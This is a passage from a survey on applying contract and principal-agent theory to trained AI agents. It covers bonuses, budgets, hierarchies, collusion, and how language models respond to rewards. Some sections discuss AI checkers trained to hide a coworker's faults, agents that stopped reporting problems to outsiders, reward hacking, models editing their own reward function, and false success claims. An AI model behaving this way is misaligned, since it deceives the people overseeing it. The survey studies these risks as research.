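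Ivanov and colleagues chose the subgame-perfect solution because it does not require the manager to stick to a plan against its own interest. They also point out that a worker still in training makes many mistakes, and under a plan built on threats the manager would punish each one, harming both sides. The first reason may matter less for software than for people, since a manager's owner could freeze its policy and let the worker's owner inspect it.

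Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* that a manager that can commit can earn more from a plan that depends on the history of the job than from any plan that depends only on the present state. In the two-step example, suppose that the same second state follows both outcomes. A manager that looks only at the present state cannot withhold pay after a bad first outcome, so it earns 1, while a manager that remembers the outcome earns 1.056.

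Bollini and colleagues found that a nearly optimal plan is easier to compute if it has a memory. Even approximating the best memoryless plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A nearly optimal plan with a memory takes only polynomial time. Although the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the job, the manager needs only the present state and a number called the *promise*, which is how much the worker can expect to gain from here on if it follows the manager's recommendations. In the plan with the single bonus of 2, the promise is 1 after a good first outcome and 0 after a bad one. The algorithm works backwards through the job and calculates, for each state and each promise on a grid, the most that the manager can earn while keeping that promise.

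### How a small error changes the worker's choice

The cheapest contract leaves the worker indifferent between two actions, so if the manager offers slightly too little, the worker switches to the other action. The results for the final state of the example are as follows.

| Bonus | Worker's action | Manager keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Free | 0.057 |
| 1.00 | Costly | 0.500 |
| 1.01 | Costly | 0.491 |
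| 1.05 | Costly | 0.455 |

Underpaying by 1% lowers the manager's payoff by 0.443, compared with 0.009 for overpaying by 1%. A manager that learns its contracts by trial and error will always have some estimation error, so it should deliberately overpay.

Ivanov and colleagues call such extra payments *nudging*. If the estimates of the worker's values can be wrong by up to E, the manager requires the recommended action to look better than every other by at least 2E, because it may have overestimated the value of the recommended action by E and underestimated that of an alternative by E. With E = 0.02, the margin is 0.04, and the bonus rises from 1 to 0.84/0.8 = 1.05. The same margin requires a larger increase in the bonus if the outcomes reveal less about the action. If the effort raised the chance of success only from 0.1 to 0.2, the bonus would have to rise by 0.4 instead of 0.05.

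The algorithm of Bollini and colleagues produces a plan from which the worker could gain up to a small amount ε by deviating, so they need a safeguard too. They change every contract p to

p′ = (1 − √ε)p + √ε r

where r is the manager's reward from the outcome. The worker now holds a small share of the manager's own interest. In a one-step job, a deviation gained the worker at most ε under the old contract. If it still pays under the new one, the manager's net gain cannot have fallen by more than √ε, since otherwise the worker's new share of that fall would outweigh ε. Over a job of H steps the manager loses at most (H + 1)√ε. With ten steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and ε = 0.0001, that is 0.11 out of a possible 10. The method does not require the manager to know which deviation tempts the worker.

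### Game trees and the Coin Game

Ivanov and colleagues reported two sets of experiments in 2024. In the first, the job was a tree of ten levels and 1,023 states. In every state the worker chose between a free action and a costly one. The outcome probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, as in the example, but costs and rewards were drawn at random. The researchers trained manager and worker at the same time instead of in full rounds, then tested the contracts on a program that always gave the exact best response. On three trees the manager came within 1 to 2% of the best possible result without any nudging. It aimed for the right action in only about 90% of states, so its errors were probably in states that seldom arise or where the choice matters little.

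The second set used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a 7 by 7 grid for 50 steps. A coin of the player's own colour earns 1 and a coin of the other colour earns 0.2. The total score is highest when each player takes only coins of its own colour, but players that learn selfishly take both. Ivanov and colleagues added a manager that recommends an action to each player and pays it for complying. In training, the manager achieved the highest possible total score with payments of just over 30% of that total. The researchers then fixed the manager's policy and trained new players from scratch to maximise their own scores plus payments. These players followed the advice in 80 to 90% of states, and their total score stayed close to the best possible. When the same overall budget was instead paid out as a constant proportion of the total score, the total was much lower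 because the payments were too large in some states and too small in others.

The Coin Game is the larger test, but it departs from the theory in two ways. The manager sees the players' actions. It also aims to maximise the players' total score rather than its own profit, and treats the cost of the payments as secondary.

Adding a second worker creates a problem, because each worker's best action then depends on the other's. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. When only one player cooperates, the cooperator's score comes first in the pairs below.

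| Arrangement | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Manager pays cooperators | 4, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Lone defector pays the cooperator 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If the manager paid each player 1 when both cooperate and nothing otherwise, neither would gain by defecting alone, but mutual defection would remain an equilibrium and learning players might settle there. In the second row, the manager also offers 2 to anyone who cooperates alone. Cooperating is then never worse than defecting, whatever the other player does, and the manager doesn't make the extra payment if both cooperate.

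Nudging was necessary on a smaller version of the Coin Game, with a 3 by 3 grid and 20 steps. Without it, the newly trained players found policies that earned them 5 to 10% more than following the advice, and the total score fell short. Raising the payments by 10% of the total score corrected this.

Players can also make contracts with each other. Ivanov and colleagues describe a method by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) in which one player proposes a rule for moving reward between the players before the game starts, and the others accept or reject it. The designers write the conditions that trigger a transfer, so the players only have to learn how large it should be. The third row of the table shows a contract of this kind. Like the outside manager's contract, it makes cooperation safe, but nobody pays anything when both players cooperate, whereas the manager pays 2 in total.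 The manager has to pay because limited liability stops it from fining a defector. However, a contract between players requires their agreement, and somebody has to know in advance which behaviour should trigger a transfer. The constant-proportion scheme in the Coin Game was a loose adaptation of this method, so its poor result is not evidence against the original.

### Rewards from a fixed budget

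A navigation app may want some drivers to take a little-used road so it can learn how fast the road is. It can see their routes and has a limited number of coupons to give away. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of problem. The manager attaches bonuses to chosen actions in chosen states, and the bonuses must total no more than a budget B, including any the worker never collects. The manager wants the best result for itself within the budget and gains nothing from money left over.

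Because the manager pays for the action itself, the smallest bonus that induces the action exactly makes up for what the worker gives up by taking it. The worker therefore ends up no better off than if the manager had offered nothing, and a bonus in a later state does not change what the worker wants earlier. For the same reason, Ivanov and colleagues' algorithm needs only one round when the manager sees the actions, and committing to a plan in advance brings no advantage.

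The budget makes the problem hard. Suppose the worker faces one of three equally likely situations. Getting it to do what the manager wants takes a bonus of 6 in the first and 5 in each of the others, and success is worth 7, 5 and 5 to the manager. With a budget of 10, the manager could pay for the first situation, which offers the most value per unit of bonus, but the remaining 4 would be too little for either of the others. It does better to pay for the other two. Choosing which situations to pay for is the knapsack problem of picking the most valuable items that fit in a bag. That problem is NP-hard, so the general problem of setting bonuses is too.

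Ben-Porat and colleagues found two kinds of job that are easier. In the first, chance affects what happens next, but each state can be reached in only one way, so the states form a tree. If the manager may exceed its budget by a small fraction, such as 1%, their algorithm runs in polynomial time and does at least as well as the best plan within the original budget. In the second kind, each action has a certain outcome. The manager can get the worker to follow a route if and only if the budget covers the difference between the worker's value for its favourite route and its value for that one. In one of their examples, the worker's favourite route is worth 8 to the worker and 2 to the manager. Another is worth 7 and 3.5, and a third is worth 6 and 5. A budget of 1 therefore gets the manager 3.5, and a budget of 2 would get it 5. There may be too many routes to list, so the algorithm rounds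 the rewards and discards every route that is no better for either party than another.

### Learning what the worker knows and wants

All these calculations assume that the manager knows how the worker will respond to a contract. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies how much the manager loses while learning this. The manager repeats the same job many times with a far-sighted worker. It must set the payment for each outcome in advance, but it sees the worker's action after each step. The manager's *regret* is its total loss relative to the best contracts.

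For one-step jobs, the regret over S repetitions grows roughly as √S if the manager knows the worker's costs and as S^(2/3) if it doesn't. Over a million repetitions, ignoring constants, the regret is 1,000 if the manager knows the costs and 10,000 if it doesn't. The earlier regret bounds for general contracts, which apply to a manager that never sees the worker's action, are much higher. For jobs of several steps, the regret also grows as √S if the manager knows the costs, but with a large constant and under further technical assumptions.

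Shu and Tian's manager offers goals and bonuses to workers whose preferences and skills it does not know, and it has to learn about several workers at once. One network predicts each worker's next action from that worker's behaviour so far, which requires the manager to infer something about what the worker is trying to do. The manager also has to experiment, but changing goals at random would end contracts before workers could fulfil them. So it sometimes gives a worker one random goal for a whole episode to see whether the worker can reach it.

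In the harder of Shu and Tian's two games, eight workers gather materials and craft items. A finished item is worth 10 to the manager, but the materials and intermediate parts are worth nothing, so the manager has to pay for several steps before it earns anything. While learning, it tends to stop paying workers before it discovers that paying them can earn a reward. Shu and Tian solved this by ignoring the payments at the start of training.

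The trained manager earned about as much as one that was told every worker's preferences and skills. It adapted when the experimenters replaced three quarters of the team every 2,000 episodes, and it did nearly as well when up to a fifth of the workers' actions were random. But the rule-following workers in these tests considered only the current offer. A worker that looked ahead might turn down a bonus of 1, hoping for 2. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) mentions a 2025 model of this problem, in which the worker may deliberately mislead a manager that is still learning.

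A manager that learns about its workers can also use that knowledge against them. If one worker's effort costs 0.8 and another's costs 0.4, with the same probabilities as before, the smallest bonuses that achieve the same result are 1 and 0.5. Offering both workers a bonus of 1 would cost the manager 0.45 more on average. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) trains a manager to offer fair contracts to workers that differ in this way. The contracts are linear, and a worker refuses any contract from which it expects to lose. The manager and workers all learn by policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward.

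The worker may also be wrong about how its actions affect the outcome. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a worker that acts optimally given such false beliefs, while the manager knows the true probabilities. Suppose the worker in the example believes that its costly action always succeeds, when the true rate is 90%. A bonus of 0.89 is then enough to make it take the action. The worker expects a rent of 0.09 but on average gets none, while the manager keeps the whole joint gain of 0.6. If the worker instead believed that the action succeeded only 70% of the time, the bonus would have to be 1.33 and the manager would keep 0.2.

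When there are more possible outcomes, the manager can promise rewards for the ones whose likelihood the worker overestimates. In simulations with five states and three steps, Yılmaz and colleagues found that managers promised more to workers with false beliefs than to workers with accurate beliefs, but paid them less. The managers gained, and the workers earned less than they expected.

The manager has to discover such beliefs before it can exploit or correct for them. In the simulations, it compared the worker's actions with the predictions of 300 candidate sets of beliefs. When the true set was among them and each job had three steps, the manager identified it within 200 jobs. When jobs had one step, it sometimes could not tell the candidates apart, and even small errors in its estimate could lead to large losses.

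### Where the assumptions hold

In Ivanov and colleagues' method, the linear program needs Q̄, the worker's estimate of what each action is worth to it. During training, the manager reads this directly from the worker's network. A company that hires someone else's agent will seldom have that access, yet it needs contracts more than an engineer who owns both networks and has little use for them. The company could train its manager on a stand-in and hope that the real worker behaves similarly. The Coin Game gives some support for this, since the manager had never met the new players in training, but they were playing the same game for the same rewards as the stand-ins. Ivanov and colleagues also suggest, but did not try, having the manager learn directly how its own return depends on the contract, using a type of network designed for functions with sudden jumps.

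Later work has mostly changed the assumptions rather than moved to much larger tasks. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) uses deep learning to design contracts for several workers at once, a case it describes as having no implementable algorithms. It avoids having to choose between equilibria by using a type of equilibrium that is unique in each game, but its workers act only once. Sreenivas and Larson's learned manager did face a worker that chose between language models, but the manager only had to pick one of 21 possible shares, over 3,000 attempts, and the worker's policy no longer changed. In none of these experiments does a manager adjust its payments during a long research or programming job while a language model decides how hard to work.

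The theory also assumes that the worker values the payment. In the experiments it does, because the payment is part of its training reward. But when a company rents out a model with fixed weights, the money goes to the company, so a contract can change the work only if the company responds by changing the model or its instructions.

Finally, the worker has to choose its best action every time. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model trained with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour does not, because it shifts only gradually towards actions with higher rewards. If the model started out equally likely to take either action in the example, the smallest bonus that works in theory, 1, would make the two equally attractive, and the model would still take the one that requires effort only half the time. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the manager's best bonus is about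 1.1. The worker then makes the effort 69% of the time, and the manager keeps 0.30 instead of 0.5.

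## Chains of command with a middle manager

An AI research service can sell an answer to a company and hire other companies' agents to do the searching. The service decides what to pay those agents, so it is a worker to its customer and a manager to the agents. The customer, which may never deal with the agents, is the *top manager*, and the service is a *middle manager*. The agents' incentive depends on how much of the top manager's payment the middle manager passes on.

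### Shares of shares

Suppose success is worth 1 to the top manager, and a worker that puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, succeeds with probability e and bears a cost of e²/2. The first-best effort is 1, which gives a joint gain of 1/2.

Without a middle manager, the top manager offers the worker a share α of the proceeds if the work succeeds and, under limited liability, nothing if it fails. The worker chooses effort e to maximise αe − e²/2, which gives e = α. The top manager keeps (1 − α)α, which is largest when α is 1/2. Effort is then 1/2, and the joint gain is 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8.

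Suppose the top manager gives a share β to a middle manager, which pays the worker α out of it. The middle manager keeps (β − α)α, which is largest when it passes on half of what it receives. The top manager keeps (1 − β)β/2, so its best offer is again 1/2. The worker's share and effort fall to 1/4, and the joint gain falls to 1/4 − 1/32 = 7/32. Each further middle manager also passes on half, so with k contracts in the chain the effort is (1/2)^k.

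| Contracts in the chain | Effort | Joint gain | Top manager keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 7/32 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 15/128 | 1/16 |

Economists call this *double marginalisation*, after supply chains in which a manufacturer and then a retailer each add a mark-up. The harm arises because the middle manager wants to keep part of the money. *BROCADE* (Shi, Lavi and Zhang, 2026) puts a broker with no interest of its own between several managers and several workers, and shows that when the broker pays out as much as it takes in, the arrangement is equivalent to having no broker.

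A top manager that can see what the worker receives can undo the damage. Suppose it reimburses the middle manager for the worker's bonus and also pays the middle manager a tenth of the remaining value. The middle manager then maximises 0.1(1 − α)α and offers the worker 1/2, just as the top manager would. Effort returns to 1/2, the middle manager earns 0.025 and the top manager keeps 0.225.

### When delegation loses nothing

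The classical work on this question mostly concerns hidden information about costs rather than hidden effort. If a top manager could communicate with everyone at no cost and the parties did not collude, contracting with each party directly would never do worse than delegating to a middle manager, because the top manager could collect the parties' information and make the same decisions the middle manager would. *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1995) found that delegation can do equally well if the top manager monitors the contributions to joint production well enough and the parties sign their contracts in a particular order.

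Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, sets out the conditions for a middle manager that does part of the work itself and buys the rest from a worker. It must commit to its contract with the top manager before it communicates with the worker. The top manager must see the total result and either the worker's pay or the middle manager's own contribution. The middle manager must also be risk neutral and able to bear a loss. The top manager can then pay it a salary plus a fraction γ of the revenue left after the worker's pay, where

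γ = 1/[1 + F(θ)/(θf(θ))]

Here θ is the middle manager's reported cost per unit of its own work, F(θ) is the probability of a cost no higher than θ, and f is the density of that distribution. If the cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, γ is 1/2. The middle manager bears the full cost of its own work but receives only half the profit, so it has a reason to buy more from the worker, which offsets its tendency to buy too little.

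The result does not hold under limited liability. The middle manager will learn the worker's cost as well as its own, and it can profit from that knowledge. The top manager can charge for this in advance, but the middle manager then loses money whenever costs turn out to be high. If it cannot bear losses, it earns a rent on the worker's information as well as its own, and the rents accumulate from level to level. McAfee and McMillan (1995) concluded in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* that the cost of a hierarchy rises with the distance between whoever has the information and whoever decides. A firm with a long hierarchy may therefore be unable to survive in a competitive industry.

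A long chain need not weaken incentives if each level's pay depends on its own observed work. Mookherjee describes a 1978 model by Calvo and Wellisz in which supervisors check their subordinates at random and employees lose pay for hours they are caught skipping. The firm can use the same arrangement to keep supervisors working at every level. If a firm with one level of supervision earns its owner more than she could produce alone, profits grow without limit as the firm adds levels.

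A middle manager can also be useful. Mookherjee and Reichelstein studied firms whose contracts can cover only a limited number of contingencies. Delegation loses some control, but it lets decisions respond to what the middle manager knows, which can outweigh the loss. Mookherjee also reports that, for certain cost distributions, a middle manager who knows every worker's cost is better than none if the workers' contributions complement each other. If the workers are close substitutes, the top manager does better to contract with them directly, because a middle manager would suppress the competition between them.

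### Intermediaries with room to manoeuvre

*Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) models a top manager who cannot communicate with the worker and can only set a list of contract menus that the middle manager may offer. The middle manager has private information and picks a menu from the list. The worker, who also has private information, then picks a contract from that menu or walks away.

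They prove that the top manager can achieve an outcome this way if and only if it could achieve the same outcome by dealing with both parties directly under a stricter condition on the worker. The middle manager has to be willing to take part and tell the truth on average, given what it expects of the worker. The worker has to be willing to do so even after learning the middle manager's private information, because the choice of menu can reveal it. Suppose a job costs the worker 3, and the top manager wants to pay it 2 when the middle manager's need is low and 6 when it is high, with both equally likely. A worker that had to decide before learning the need would accept, since its expected pay is 4. Through a middle manager, an offer of 2 reveals that the need is low, so the worker refuses.

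How much the top manager loses by working through a middle manager depends on the task. For a purchasing division that values each unit more than the organisation does, the best rule under fairly standard assumptions is to cap its expected spending and give it complete freedom below the cap. A seller loses no revenue by working through an intermediary if it ties the resale price to the wholesale price and offers to buy the goods back. But suppose two partners own an asset and the top manager wants it to go to whichever of them values it more. If their values follow the same distribution and neither owns more than three quarters, the top manager can always arrange this by dealing with both partners, but never by working through one of them.

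*Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) models a requester that hires through an online platform. The requester sees the result of the job but not how the platform chose the worker. In the paper's example, success is worth 4 and either of two workers succeeds half the time, so a finished job is worth 2 on average. Each worker's cost is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

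If the requester gives the platform a share α of the value, the platform expects to receive 2α for the job. It hires the cheaper worker if that worker's cost is below α, and otherwise leaves the job undone. Hiring workers with somewhat higher costs would still bring in more than it pays them, but it would also raise the price the platform pays to cheap ones. The requester keeps

2(1 − α)[1 − (1 − α)²]

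which is largest, at 0.77, when α is about 0.42. With direct access to the workers it would always hire the cheaper one, pay that worker the other's cost, and keep 1.33. The platform earns only about 0.31, much less than the requester loses, because a third of the jobs go undone.

Bai and colleagues prove that a fixed share is the best contract in their model whenever all workers are equally likely to produce each result, even if their costs follow different distributions. They also show that, under a standard condition on costs and with workers who are alike in advance, the requester gets at most 3.03 times as much from direct access to the workers as from going through the platform. The gap disappears as the number of workers grows. With ten workers in the example, the requester keeps 1.43 through the platform and 1.82 without it. One of the ten will probably have a low cost, so a small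 share is enough to get the job done.

### A supervisor who can be bribed

A middle manager may also have to report on the worker. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal article 1986) gives the example of an engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. The top manager sees only that the pieces arrived. If the top manager pays both people openly and they exchange nothing in secret, it can give the engineer a fixed salary, because the engineer then gains nothing by lying.

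Secret payments change this. If the top manager penalises the worker for faulty pieces, the worker will pay the engineer to report fewer. If it penalises the engineer instead, and the engineer hires the worker under a later contract that the top manager does not control, the two will agree to under-report and share the proceeds. In this example the top manager learns nothing and should not employ an engineer. If it can observe a later sign of quality, it can tie the engineer's pay to that, and an engineer may again be worth hiring.

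In the 1986 model, as Mookherjee describes it, the supervisor sometimes finds proof of how productive the worker's conditions are. It can hide the proof but cannot forge it. To put numbers on this, suppose an easy job costs the worker 3 and a hard one costs it 5. The top manager cannot tell them apart and pays 5 for either, so the worker gains 2 on every easy job. With proof that a job was easy, the top manager would pay only 3. The worker would therefore pay up to 2 for the supervisor's silence, and the top manager has to ensure that

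reward for reporting ≥ what the worker gains from silence

If half the jobs are easy and the supervisor finds proof in half of those, a reward of 2 costs 0.5 per job on average. A risk-neutral supervisor will accept a salary 0.5 lower, so the top manager loses nothing. A risk-averse supervisor wants extra pay for the irregular income. The top manager may then prefer to reduce what the worker stands to gain, which lowers the possible bribe but also weakens the worker's incentives.

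Tirole expected most hidden payments to be favours rather than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually took their employees' side. People who work together for a long time can enforce agreements that no court would uphold, and Tirole thought this helped to explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the case of a worker who pays the supervisor not to look in the first place.

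The remedy for stacked shares, in which the top manager reimburses the worker's bonus, is open to the same abuse. The middle manager can raise the bonus from 1/2 to 1 and have the worker secretly return half. The worker's effort does not change, but the middle manager earns 0.25 instead of 0.025 and the top manager keeps nothing. Contracting with everyone directly is also vulnerable to collusion, since competing suppliers can agree to overstate their costs. According to *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006), allowing for collusion typically widens the range of cases in which delegation does as well as any other arrangement.

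### Who should check whom

When the top manager doesn't understand the work, it may have to rely on workers to check each other. Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, place tasks on a line from 0 to 1. Each task has a right answer, A or B, and the top manager knows only the answer at 0. Two tasks a distance d apart have the same answer with probability

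1/2 + (1/2)e^(−λd)

where λ sets how quickly the resemblance fades. A worker who makes an effort, at cost c, learns the right answer to its own task. An idle worker's answer carries no information. The top manager can pay a worker only according to how well the answers agree.

If a worker gets a bonus only when its answer matches that of someone at distance d who is known to exert effort, the smallest bonus that induces effort is 2ce^(λd), and the worker earns c(1 + e^(λd)) on average. Both amounts rise with distance, so it is cheaper to have a worker checked by someone whose task is close to its own. The table shows the average payments for two workers at 0.5 and 1 when c = λ = 1.

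| Who checks whom | Near worker | Far worker | Total | Could both idle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top manager checks both | 2.65 | 3.72 | 6.37 | No |
| Top manager checks the far worker, and both check the near one | 2.13 | 3.72 | 5.85 | No |
| Top manager checks the near worker, who checks the far one | 2.65 | 2.65 | 5.30 | No |
| As above, but the far worker also checks the near one | 2.13 | 2.65 | 4.78 | Yes |

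The last arrangement is the cheapest because it uses the most information. But each worker's bonus depends on the other's effort, so if each expects the other to idle, both will. Ichihashi and colleagues therefore require contracts under which everyone works whatever they expect of the others, which takes bonuses very slightly larger than the minimum. They prove that the cheapest such contract is always a chain. The top manager checks the worker whose task is closest to its own expertise, that worker checks the next, and no one's pay depends on the reports of anyone further down.

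The chain gives the top manager a reason to choose tasks that are close together and close to what it already knows. With four workers, λ = 1 and an effort cost of 0.1, it spaces the tasks about 0.16 apart, although a spacing of 0.22 would yield the most useful information. The manager can largely avoid this distortion by assigning tasks randomly and privately. Most of the time the workers get well-spaced tasks, but occasionally two get the same or nearly the same task, with a very large bonus for agreeing. No worker can tell which case it is in, so they all make the effort.

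### Copies of one model as worker and checker

None of these theorems is about trained networks, so we can only infer how they apply to learned agents. Two copies of a language model have no money to exchange, and neither can transfer its training reward to the other. One copy could make a side payment only by doing something that raises the other's reward. For example, a coder might leave its reviewer an easier task, or later approve the reviewer's own code.

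A checker that shares the team's reward can have a reason to hide faults even without a bribe. Suppose the team earns 1 if the checker approves its program and a stricter test doesn't later find a fault. If the program has a fault, the test finds it with probability q. The checker then expects 1 − q if it hides the fault and 0 if it reports it, so training will teach it to report only if reporting earns an extra reward above 1 − q. This is Tirole's condition again, with the team's expected loss from a report in place of the bribe. The extra reward must exceed 0.1 when q = 0.9 and 0.8 when q = 0.2.

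If the checker is rewarded only for a correct verdict, the worker's loss does not affect the checker's reward, so any positive reward favours honesty. In principle this works even when the checker and the worker are the same network under different instructions, as long as the algorithm uses only the checker's reward to train the checker's words. But habits learned in one role may carry over to the other, and the two copies are likely to overlook the same mistakes.

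An engineer can provide the extra reward more easily than a firm can, since it costs the engineer no money. But a language model, unlike Tirole's supervisor, can forge evidence. Rewarding the checker for every fault it reports would train it to invent faults, so someone still has to verify some of its reports.

The available experiments are consistent with this reasoning but do not prove it. Zarov and colleagues trained agents on one collective reward, and the agents largely stopped reporting problems to outsiders in two of three scenarios, but no comparison group had separate rewards. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that had not trained with the coders approved almost no cheats, so a checker does not automatically side with a worker when both are language models.

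Mutual checking looks especially risky between copies, because idle copies may all make the same guess. Suppose both workers in the table's last arrangement idle and answer A out of habit. The far worker then collects its bonus every time and earns 3.30, compared with 1.65 after costs if both work. The near worker earns 1.65 instead of 1.13. The chain avoids this problem because the near worker has to match an answer that the top manager knows independently.

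If one company owns both the worker and the checker, it receives both payments and cares about their total, so it behaves like Tirole's colluding pair without any secret transfer. In the easy-jobs example, each honest report costs the company 2 in lost income from the worker. If the customer pays less than 2 for the report, the company gains by training or instructing its checker to stay silent. A checker from an unrelated company does not create this conflict.

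### A middle manager with a flawed aim

A learned middle manager may also determine the worker's reward, for instance by setting the worker's subgoals and judging whether they have been met. A laboratory that owns the whole chain does not need each level to pass on only a share of its reward. Even if the manager passed on only a quarter of the reward, as in the chain with two contracts, the engineer could multiply the worker's reward by four and restore the first best.

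Multiplying the reward does not help if the manager is pursuing the wrong thing. We can treat each manager's aim and the worker's reward as directions, and measure the value of the worker's effort to a manager by the cosine of the angle between that manager's aim and the reward. Suppose the cosine between the top manager's aim and the middle manager's is 0.8, perhaps because the middle manager's training favoured quick answers, and the cosine between the middle manager's aim and the reward it writes is also 0.8. If the two errors are unrelated, the worker's effort is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the top manager. If they point the same way, it is worth only 0.28, and if they cancel, it is worth the full 1. The middle manager sees a value of 0.8 in every case, so it cannot detect the problem from its own results.

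The closest experimental evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, whose cheating planner passed on hacks through its plans alone. They did not test whether flaws pass as easily through rewards that a manager writes.

An engineer could limit the rewards that the middle manager is allowed to write, much as Thereze and Vaidya's top manager limits the menus. Their spending cap works because the top manager knows that the division will err towards buying too much. If nobody knows which way a trained manager errs, deciding which rewards to forbid is much harder.

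The engineer could also give the worker some of the top manager's own reward, as Vezhnevets and colleagues did when they trained their worker on both the game score and obedience. If we picture the objectives as directions, weighting the two rewards equally raises the worst case from 0.28 to 0.8. However, the worker's reward then becomes noisy, as team rewards are, because the top manager's result also depends on everyone else in the chain.

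## How trained agents respond to contracts

Economic theory assumes that a worker wants its payment and picks the action that earns the most. Training with reward changes what a neural network does, but it may not make the network want reward. A contract can therefore affect a trained worker in several ways, only some of which involve the worker considering the terms and choosing how to respond.

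### Whether training makes a model want its reward

Turner argued in 2022 that a robot trained with policy-gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms, and rewarded for putting trash in a bin will probably come to pursue that goal rather than the reward. Suppose the robot learns that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button. It could seize the button, but its training has strengthened trash collection, not decisions made for the sake of reward. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would change the robot's weights and could make it stop collecting trash.

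Turner argued that training need not produce a model that aims at reward, even though it selects whatever earns the most reward, because it also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If a program earns reward only by reaching the one red object in a room, training favours aiming at red objects as much as aiming at reward. This argument is weaker when a model can earn reward without doing the task. A model that aims at reward will exploit a faulty test, while one that aims to write correct programs will not, so training on enough faulty tests would favour the model that aims at reward.

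A model's behaviour in training may not settle what motivates it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that models with quite different motivations can all behave in the way that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a wider family of similar motivations plausible.

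Turner has since withdrawn his argument that a model was very unlikely to come to want reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. A language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He therefore considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously (*2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner, 2025). He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He does not count hard-coded test answers as evidence against his view, since a model can exploit a badly specified task without caring about the reward signal. He concedes that nobody has a reliable test for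 reward-seeking that stops short of tampering. One commenter thought that recent models do want to "solve the task" as the tests define it, which is closer to the reward than to what people intended.

### Terms in a prompt, rewards in training and payments to an owner

A designer can often predict how a contract will change a model's behaviour without determining the model's objective, but has to know how the contract reaches the model. Suppose the obituary worker receives 6 for a correct report. A thorough search then earns it 0.8 × 6 − 3 = 1.8 on average, and idling earns 1.2.

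If the manager writes these terms in the worker's prompt, the worker receives no payment and its weights don't change. The worker can still work out that the thorough search earns more and act on that, if earlier training taught it to pursue objectives stated in a prompt. It may instead ignore the numbers and search thoroughly because the manager asked it to.

If an engineer uses the same terms as a training reward, the learning algorithm strengthens thorough searches because they earn 0.6 more on average. However, the algorithm can strengthen only what the model sometimes tries, so a bonus has no effect on a model that never searches thoroughly. The learned behavior also remains in the model's weights after the rewards stop.

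When a customer pays the model's owner, the work changes only if the owner changes the model, its token limit or its instructions. Contract theory fits this case most easily because companies want money.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes another kind of reward for personal assistants that work for the same user over weeks or months. The worker is the agent itself (the model with its memory and tools), and it would gain or lose access to stronger models, tokens, memory and permissions according to its verified results. Su argues that such terms can influence an agent only if they change what it can do, what it receives or what it believes.

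Su ran two models on 60 tasks, for 240 runs in total. Persuasive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Allocating more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. At that ratio, the extra resources produce more successes per unit of cost only if the agent would otherwise succeed less than 21% of the time (1/4.8). But extra compute can help a model whether or not it is given as a reward, so the experiment does not show that the agents responded to an incentive.

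The rest of Su's evidence comes from a simulation in which Su programmed how the agent responds to incentives. The proposed system raised the value produced per unit of resources from 7.09 to 16.67 and cut the share of success claims that were false from 33% to 12%. Su also offers a proof that an agent will keep working hard if it has a long future to lose. The proof assumes that any slacking is certain to end the arrangement, but a lazy agent can succeed by luck and a hard-working one can fail. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* is therefore best read as a design that still needs a real test.

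### A game about helping at one's own expense

Malenfant tested whether language models follow payoffs that they read in a prompt. In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, each of two agents chooses an option for its own case. The options' values are visible, but one option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. If the options are worth 9, 7 and 4 and the first is unsafe, the right choice is the one worth 7.

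Each agent first decides whether to answer an easy question of its own or pay a cost k to look up the danger in the other's case. An agent that looks it up can then post an anonymous warning. Finally, both agents choose their options. The score averages the following amounts over the two agents:

0.35 for a correct answer to its own question + 0.15 for the right option + 0.50 if both agents choose the right option − k for a lookup

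An agent that helps loses k as well as the 0.35, and its warning directly benefits only its partner. Its own gain comes through the team bonus, so the game has the weak incentives described in Holmström's theorem on teams. The models did not train on the game before the main tests. Malenfant ran two kinds of experiment, one with a scripted partner and one in which the model controlled both agents.

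### Helping a partner whose behaviour is fixed

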